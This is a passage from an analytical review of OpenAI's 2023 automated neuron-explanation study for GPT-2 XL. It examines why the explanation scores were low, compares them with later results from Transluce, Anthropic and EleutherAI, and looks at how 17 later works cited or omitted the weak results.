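Each average covers 960 neurons for GPT-3.5 and 480 for GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, the simpler prompt raised the score by 30% on random neurons and 21% on the others. With GPT-4, both differences could be due to chance. The comparison in the last column slightly favors OpenAI's prompt, because the researchers chose those neurons by the scores GPT-4 received with that prompt.

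OpenAI used GPT-4, so these results give little reason to blame its low average on the prompt's layout. Even the highest average in the table, 0.293, corresponds to less than 9% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Lee and colleagues' simpler prompt does need fewer than half as many tokens.

The researchers also checked how similar in meaning their new explanations were to OpenAI's published ones. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the simpler prompt brought the explanations closer to OpenAI's for every group of neurons. A weaker model can therefore imitate GPT-4 better with a clearer prompt, but its explanations are not necessarily more accurate, because some of OpenAI's were wrong.

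### Transluce's higher averages

A year later, the research group Transluce reported much higher scores. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert.

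It would be easy to read this as a rise from OpenAI's 0.15 to 0.61 in seventeen months. But nearly everything about the test had changed:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini, with extra training for the task |
| Simulator | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with extra training for the task |
| Scoring excerpts | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |
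| Neurons behind the average | 307,200 | 100 |

Llama's neurons can also have large negative activations, so Transluce described each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. For each side, Transluce's explainer wrote 25 descriptions, and the simulator picked the best.

Changing the simulator alone made a large difference to the scores. When Transluce scored the same descriptions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no special training for the task, the average fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The share of variance that the automatic descriptions accounted for fell from about 37% to 14%.

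A score can depend so heavily on the simulator because strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron activates equally strongly on five of 640 tokens, and a simulator given a perfect explanation predicts all five. If it also wrongly predicts activation on 1% of the other tokens, the score is only about 0.66. On random text where the neuron activates on one token in 5,000, the same error rate lowers the score to about 0.14. Fairly small weaknesses in GPT-4 as a simulator may therefore explain some of OpenAI's low scores.

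The human descriptions also suggest that a better explainer doesn't account for the whole increase. They averaged 0.55 without the trained explainer, while OpenAI's human explanations had scored low. Some of that difference may be due to the writer, an author of the study whom Transluce selected from four human experts for consistently higher scores. But the same descriptions scored only 0.34 with the untrained simulator, so the choice of simulator also contributed a good deal.

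The automatic descriptions scored 0.06 higher than the human ones, a statistically significant lead, but the explainer had more attempts. It had 25, while the human expert, who could see the simulator's score and revise, tried about three descriptions per neuron. The lead also shrank to 0.04 with the untrained simulator.

Still, one example from Transluce's work suggests that a neuron with a low score may have a good short description that the explainer missed. Choi and colleagues show five descriptions of one neuron from the same explainer, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one mentions word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the others refer to things like technical terms and official documents. Because four of the five scored low, an explainer that had written only one of them would have had an 80% chance of leaving the neuron recorded as poorly explained.

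Transluce chose this single example to illustrate the method, but the average score also rose as the explainer wrote more descriptions, with most of the gain coming from the first few. The best of many descriptions may score well partly by luck, so Transluce tested the chosen descriptions on new text. Their scores fell by only 0.04 on average, so by that measure most of the gain was not due to luck.

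Transluce's scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas OpenAI's fell with depth. So the poor results in GPT-2 XL's later layers may not apply to every model or procedure.

The doubt about broad explanations remains. Four-fifths of Transluce's scoring excerpts were top excerpts, compared with half of OpenAI's. Users of Transluce's interface found "bible" neurons that activate on text unrelated to the Bible. Transluce's researchers concluded that they needed more precise descriptions and a score that measures precision. They also warned that specially training a simulator might teach it to pick up links between wording and activations that a human reader would not understand.

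Dependence on the scoring procedure remains a problem for the field. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to choices in the procedure, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the evaluation data.

### Neurons that are easier to describe by their effects

A neuron can also score badly because its explanation describes the wrong thing. OpenAI's explanations described the text that activates a neuron, but for some neurons it may be simpler to describe what the neuron makes the model do next. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives the example of a sparse autoencoder feature that makes a model produce words connected with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description.

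The researchers compared how well they could explain features by the text that activates them and by their effects. Features that were harder to explain by their activating text were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects. The relationship was weak and concerned features in a different model, so it can't show how many of GPT-2 XL's neurons fit this pattern. But it means that a low score, which applies only to descriptions of a neuron's input, doesn't prove that the neuron has no simple role.

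### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI's announcement had already said that the explanations did not cover downstream effects, which is the limit that Huang and colleagues' intervention test exposed. Readers therefore had no reason to expect the explanations to identify the neurons behind a behavior. The announcement had also said that neurons might respond to many things, which is the most likely reason for the low recall in the audit.

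OpenAI's warning about precision was less complete. Bills and colleagues wrote that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the text in their study. This partly covers the audit's result, because GPT-3.5 wrote many of the test sentences. But a sentence about a talented artist or a garden in bloom is not unusual, and the announcement would not have led a reader to expect the best explanations to fail on one in three ordinary uses of the words they name.

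The paper said that GPT-4 tended to write explanations that were too broad. OpenAI's score could not show how serious this was, because ten excerpts rarely contain the text that would prove an explanation wrong. OpenAI was most open about the fact that most explanations scored poorly, but the over 1,000 it counted as good had passed a test that could easily miss their errors. Its researchers acknowledged the score's bias toward recall in 2024, thirteen months after the announcement.

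## How later work cited the result (2023 to 2026)

Researchers usually cited OpenAI's study for its method or its score, and most did not mention how poorly the explanations had scored. Of 17 citing works, five mention its weak results, two cite it as a success, six discuss only the method, and four use the score as a yardstick for something else. The 17 works were hand-picked and only three date from 2025 or later, so the counts can't show how common each kind of citation is or whether it changed over time. Each work counts once, based mainly on the passage where it describes the study.

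### Works that report weak results

On the first page of their October 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues called OpenAI's approach impressive but "still preliminary". They wrote that it could not explain the vast majority of neurons well, and they made this point before describing how the method works.

Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's high-scoring explanations and concluded that it seemed risky to depend on them for other tasks. A month later, Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's published explanations as a standard for their own. They mostly chose neurons with high scores, which they took as a sign that the published explanations were "highly accurate".

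Pichat and colleagues repeat the low average. Atkinson and Feucht, in class notes from the Bau laboratory, see some value in the poor performance because it measures how much work is left. That is a good reason to publish a low score, but only if a higher score means better explanations. Transluce's results showed that changing the simulator can raise a score substantially without improving the explanations.

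*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most recent example, calls OpenAI's procedure the "standard auto-interpretability pipeline" in its main text and uses a version of it. It reports only in an appendix that about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.33%, scored at least 0.8. This figure is the minimum OpenAI announced, and the count from the released data is higher.

### Praise and borrowing

The strongest praise in the sample comes from EleutherAI's 2024 paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which calls the study "one of the most successful approaches to automated interpretability". "Influential" would have been a safer word, because "successful" could suggest that the explanations were good, and for the typical neuron they were not. EleutherAI probably meant that the approach had done better than its rivals or had attracted many followers,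 since the paper's abstract begins by saying that neurons usually have no simple interpretation, and later sections criticise OpenAI's way of scoring.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) calls OpenAI's approach "promising" because it works towards interpretability at scale. It also describes GPT-4 as a tool for explaining the "inner workings" of models like itself, although GPT-4 had explained a much smaller and older model. The researchers studied why certain attention heads activate neurons that predict a particular next token. They had GPT-4 explain when each head was active, then measured how accurately it could classify new prompts using that explanation, so their conclusions rest on their own test and not on OpenAI's scores.

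Other papers use or describe the method without judging the results. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes OpenAI's method and adapts its simulation test to image models. It also warns that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the study in one sentence, about GPT-4 generating and simulating explanations, and doesn't mention that OpenAI scored them. It credits a later Anthropic paper with using predicted activations to rate explanations, which OpenAI had done a year earlier.

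In July 2024, EleutherAI used OpenAI's type of score to check two of its own tests, detection and fuzzing, which take less compute. The average of the two tests' scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the older score. EleutherAI called this an important sanity check but did not regard the older score as the "ground truth". That caution is sensible, because a new test that catches errors the old one misses should sometimes disagree with it. The disagreement could also come from new mistakes, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

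Researchers probably moved away from OpenAI's procedure as much because of cost as because of accuracy. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing.

In 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also discussed OpenAI's method, focusing on whether its measure can detect a wrong explanation rather than on the low scores. That question matters most for the neurons that scored well.

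### The score as a yardstick for sparse autoencoders

Within months of OpenAI's announcement, other researchers were using its scoring method to argue for studying the features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons. They had trained SAEs and needed evidence that the features were easier to understand. OpenAI's method let them measure this without human raters.

An early attempt was the LessWrong post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, from the summer of 2023, which studied Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI. For each feature, the researchers kept the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, showed GPT-4 five of them, and had GPT-3.5 simulate the feature on five more and on five random excerpts. They say they were following OpenAI, which may explain why accounts of OpenAI's procedure disagree about whether GPT-4 saw five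 excerpts or 20.

In one feed-forward layer, the SAE features scored higher than the neurons. The features may have had an unfair advantage, because each has a learned threshold that sets weaker activations to zero, removing fluctuations that no explanation could predict. Without the thresholds, the features still had higher top-and-random scores than the neurons. Giving random directions a similar threshold did not noticeably change their scores. On random excerpts alone, however, explanations of the features became almost useless without the thresholds, so some of the gain on ordinary text came from ignoring weak activations.

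The researchers also scored features from the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. Surprisingly, these features scored no higher than the list's individual entries, which nobody expected to have clear meanings. But when the researchers scored the top excerpts and the random excerpts separately, the features scored higher on both.

The reason is that some entries stay high throughout an excerpt. An entry might be high all through text that consists largely of numbers, for example. GPT-4 can explain it as responding to "numeric values, sequences, and lists", and the simulator can then predict high activation for every token in such text and low activation elsewhere. If the simulator predicts only which excerpts are high, the score is

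$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B + W}}$$

where $B$ is the variance between the averages of the two kinds of excerpt and $W$ is the variance within them. Suppose activations average 8 in the top excerpts and 1 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each group. With equal numbers of tokens in the two groups, $B$ is 12.25 and $W$ is 1, so the score is 0.96. Yet the explanation says nothing about which tokens within an excerpt activate the entry most, and on the top excerpts alone it would have no predictive value.

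The researchers concluded that top-and-random scoring "can be very misleading". They may have made the problem worse by choosing excerpts with a high average activation, whereas OpenAI chose those with a high activation on any single token. A neuron that activates strongly on one word in an excerpt does not cause this problem, so the problem is unlikely to have inflated many of OpenAI's scores.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues developed the comparison into a paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in September 2023. They compared 150 SAE features in each layer with the same number of entries from the residual stream, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the SAE features had higher average scores than the alternatives, but this advantage shrank with depth and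 had nearly disappeared by the last layer.

Cunningham and colleagues showed the averages only in charts, but they gave exact scores for the first five features in one layer:

| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
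| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The features are in arbitrary order, so the researchers did not pick these five for their high scores. Their average score is 0.31, about twice the average for GPT-2 XL's neurons, but five features are too few for a reliable estimate. The subject model and the simulator were also different. Even if 0.31 were typical, it would correspond to only about 9% of the variance. The phrase "highly interpretable" in the paper's title is a better description of the features relative to the alternatives than of these scores.

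The researchers also tried SAEs on feed-forward layers, where they could compare the features with neurons as OpenAI had defined them. They called the outcome a "mixed success" because many features were easier to explain than neurons, but many others never activated on the text. In one example, an SAE had twice as many features as there were neurons, but fewer than half of those features were active enough to score. The average score leaves out inactive features, so it can be high even if the SAE captures only part of what the layer does.

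Cunningham and colleagues checked whether their result depended on top-activating excerpts by scoring random excerpts alone. The scores fell, as OpenAI's had, but their features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. They thanked Wu, Saunders, Bills, Tillman and Mossing from OpenAI's team for discussions about their experiments, so they were well placed to know the method's weaknesses.

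Their description of the 2023 result was still generous. They wrote that studying neurons had had "some success", and that GPT-4's explanations were very close to the average quality of human ones. They did not mention there that the human explanations had also scored low. This omission is odd because the low scores would have helped their case, as no other evidence showed on such a scale how hard neurons were to explain. They based their argument on polysemanticity instead, so the omission does not look self-serving.

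### Anthropic's changes to the test

In October 2023, Anthropic published a similar comparison on its interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer language model. They followed OpenAI's approach but had Anthropic's own model, Claude, write the explanations and make the predictions, and they sampled the test text differently.

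For a rare feature, OpenAI's mix of top and random excerpts mainly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. Anthropic's researchers instead divided each feature's activations into 11 bands by strength and drew half of the scoring text from across the bands. Claude made 540 predictions for each feature, on 60 passages of nine tokens each. The researchers then weighted the passages to correct for the uneven sampling.

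They also used a rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank by size. This rewards Claude for correctly predicting which tokens activate the feature more than others, even if it gets the amounts wrong. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, the feature scored zero. OpenAI's code gives no score in that case, so the two averages would not be comparable even for the same neurons.

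The features scored significantly higher than the neurons. Anthropic published these scores as a chart, but gave figures for two other tests:

| Test | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating (median; above 8 counts as "quite interpretable") | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy in predicting which next tokens the unit makes more likely (guessing scores 50%) | 74% | 58% |

A median rating of 0 meant that the annotator could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that most neurons are hard to explain, and the ratings did not rely on a simulator, which was one possible cause of OpenAI's low scores. The evidence is limited because the only annotator was one of the authors, though one who did not know which items were features, and because the subject model was far simpler than GPT-2 XL. The researchers also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features,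 about 11%, because they activated never or extremely rarely.

Anthropic's results make the comparison between features and neurons more convincing than OpenAI's score could on its own. A constant error in the score would not change which of the two ranked higher, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later noted that the error grows as features become rarer. SAE features are designed to be rare, so the score may overrate their explanations more than it overrates those of neurons. Human ratings across the whole range of activation also favored the features, and they are much less open to that objection.

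### Later yardsticks

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, used the score to test a new method that lets only a few of a small model's units stay active on each input during training, in the hope of giving each unit a clearer role. GPT-4o mini explained and simulated every neuron. The average score was 0.46 for one model trained this way and 0.41 for an ordinary one, or about 21% and 17% of the variance.

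The difference is small, and the researchers scored only one of their new models because of the cost. The ordinary model's 0.41 is nearly three times the average for GPT-2 XL, but this does not show that neurons in general had become easier to explain, because both of the 2025 models were trained only on simple stories with the vocabulary of a small child.

Ferrao and colleagues describe the score as "quantifying the explanation's accuracy". By 2025 there was good reason to doubt that description, and their introduction cites the OpenAI paper that had criticized the score the year before. But they call their tests indirect measures of interpretability, and several other tests also favored the new models, so the higher score is only part of the evidence for their conclusion.

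Such scores are also a problematic way to judge a model because a high score may have little to do with anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on trained Pythia models and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the usual automatic scores were similar for both. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, and an explanation can describe that pattern.

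In 2023, Anthropic's researchers examined a randomised version of their one-layer model. They found many features for single words but could not make much sense of the others. Inspecting the features by hand therefore revealed a difference between the trained and randomised models that automatic scores can miss. A trained model's score is more informative when researchers also report the score for a randomised copy.

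*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that most studies count every feature equally, even though a few account for much of the activity. Across the SAEs it examines, the ten features that activate most often, out of thousands, supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. It also finds that the features that contribute most tend to be less interpretable than the rest. OpenAI's average has the same limitation, since a neuron that barely affects GPT-2 XL's output counts as much as one that constantly shapes it.

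Some recent papers use scores derived from OpenAI's but credit them to later work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an "AutoInterp" score for neurons in a new type of model. GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the contexts that activate it most strongly, then predicts whether each of 20 new contexts activates it. Ten of them do, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. The new model's neurons average 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

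The paper credits this score to EleutherAI's 2024 paper and a 2025 benchmark, and says that the score agrees closely with human judgments. So the paper is not one of the 17 works, but it shows how a warning can be dropped when other researchers adopt a method. Ten inactive contexts will often fail to reveal that an explanation is too broad, which is nearly the same weakness that critics had found in OpenAI's score.

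Three years after OpenAI's study found low scores, descriptions of the ordinary model's neurons still did only somewhat better than guessing in this test, with a score of 0.605.

### OpenAI's own references

In its July 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher, OpenAI said it planned to automate the search for problematic behavior and "problematic internals (automated interpretability)". In a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, the words in brackets link to the May study.

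That passage has no scores and does not mention that most explanations were poor. It also uses the present tense, as though the search for problematic internals were already under way. OpenAI knew that search was still far off. Two months earlier, Jeff Wu, who co-led the neuron project, had told TechCrunch that most of the explanations "score quite poorly". Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* quotes the remark.

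OpenAI's June 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders criticises the study's explanation score for depending too much on recall, but doesn't repeat the low average for neurons. By then the researchers were studying features instead of neurons, including 16 million in an autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

They also looked for a cheaper way to measure precision, because using GPT-4 as the simulator was "extremely expensive". They chose an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that explains a feature with short patterns of tokens instead of an English sentence. It takes text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time to see which matter, and turns those that don't into wildcards. A computer can check the resulting pattern against a large amount of text without using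 a language model.

These patterns can express much less than a sentence. For one feature, a pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted activation but missed almost half of the activations. For another feature, both figures were about 0.05. The researchers described the method as an initial exploration and still hoped to find an affordable way to estimate the precision of explanations in English.

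### Which omissions mislead

The table sorts all 17 works by their main use of the study. "Method only" includes works that criticise the method.

| Main use | Work | Year | What it reports or borrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports weak results | Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Most neurons not explained well |
| Reports weak results | Huang and colleagues | 2023 | Errors in the highest-scoring explanations |
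| Reports weak results | Atkinson and Feucht | 2024 | Poor performance as a measure of the work left |
| Reports weak results | Pichat and colleagues | 2024 | The average score of 0.15 |
| Reports weak results | *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | 2026 | The share scoring at least 0.8, in an appendix |
| Success | *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* | 2024 | A "promising" approach |
| Success | *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* | 2024 | "One of the most successful approaches" |
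| Method only | OpenAI, alignment plan | 2023 | A way to find problems inside models |
| Method only | *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* | 2024 | Simulation, adapted to image models |
| Method only | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | 2024 | The score's dependence on recall |
| Method only | EleutherAI | 2024 | Simulation, as a check on cheaper tests |
| Method only | *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | 2024 | Background on automatic explanation |
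| Method only | Oikarinen, Yan and Weng | 2025 | Whether the measure detects wrong explanations |
| Yardstick | *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* | 2023 | SAE features against neurons |
| Yardstick | Cunningham and colleagues | 2023 | SAE features against other directions |
| Yardstick | Transformer Circuits Thread | 2023 | SAE features against neurons, with new sampling |
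| Yardstick | Ferrao and colleagues | 2025 | Neurons in two kinds of model |

Whether omitting the low scores misleads readers depends on what the citing work argues. A researcher who uses the simulation test on image models makes no claim about GPT-2 XL, so the low scores aren't relevant. A paper that criticises the scoring doesn't mislead by omitting them either, because its readers will trust the explanations less even if they never see the figure of 0.15.

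When later works use the score to make comparisons, its bias toward recall matters more than its low average. Readers can understand a comparison between 0.46 and 0.41 without knowing what GPT-2 XL's neurons scored, but they need to know that the test tends to fail to catch explanations that are too broad. The LessWrong post and Anthropic both told readers about problems with mixing top and random excerpts, and Cunningham and colleagues also reported random-only scores. Ferrao and colleagues gave less warning than these earlier works, although they had more published criticism to draw on.

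Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with human explanations is more misleading than most of the omissions. "Close to human quality" sounds like high praise to readers who don't know that the human explanations also scored low. The comparison has little effect on the paper's argument, because its main result comes from new experiments.

OpenAI's July 2023 plan has the most serious omission. The company proposed using automated interpretability to check whether a powerful AI system was safe, which depends on good explanations, but didn't mention that most explanations had been poor in the only large trial so far. OpenAI was describing a research programme, not a finished tool, and it linked to an announcement in which it acknowledged the low scores, though the sentence containing the link gave readers no reason to follow it.
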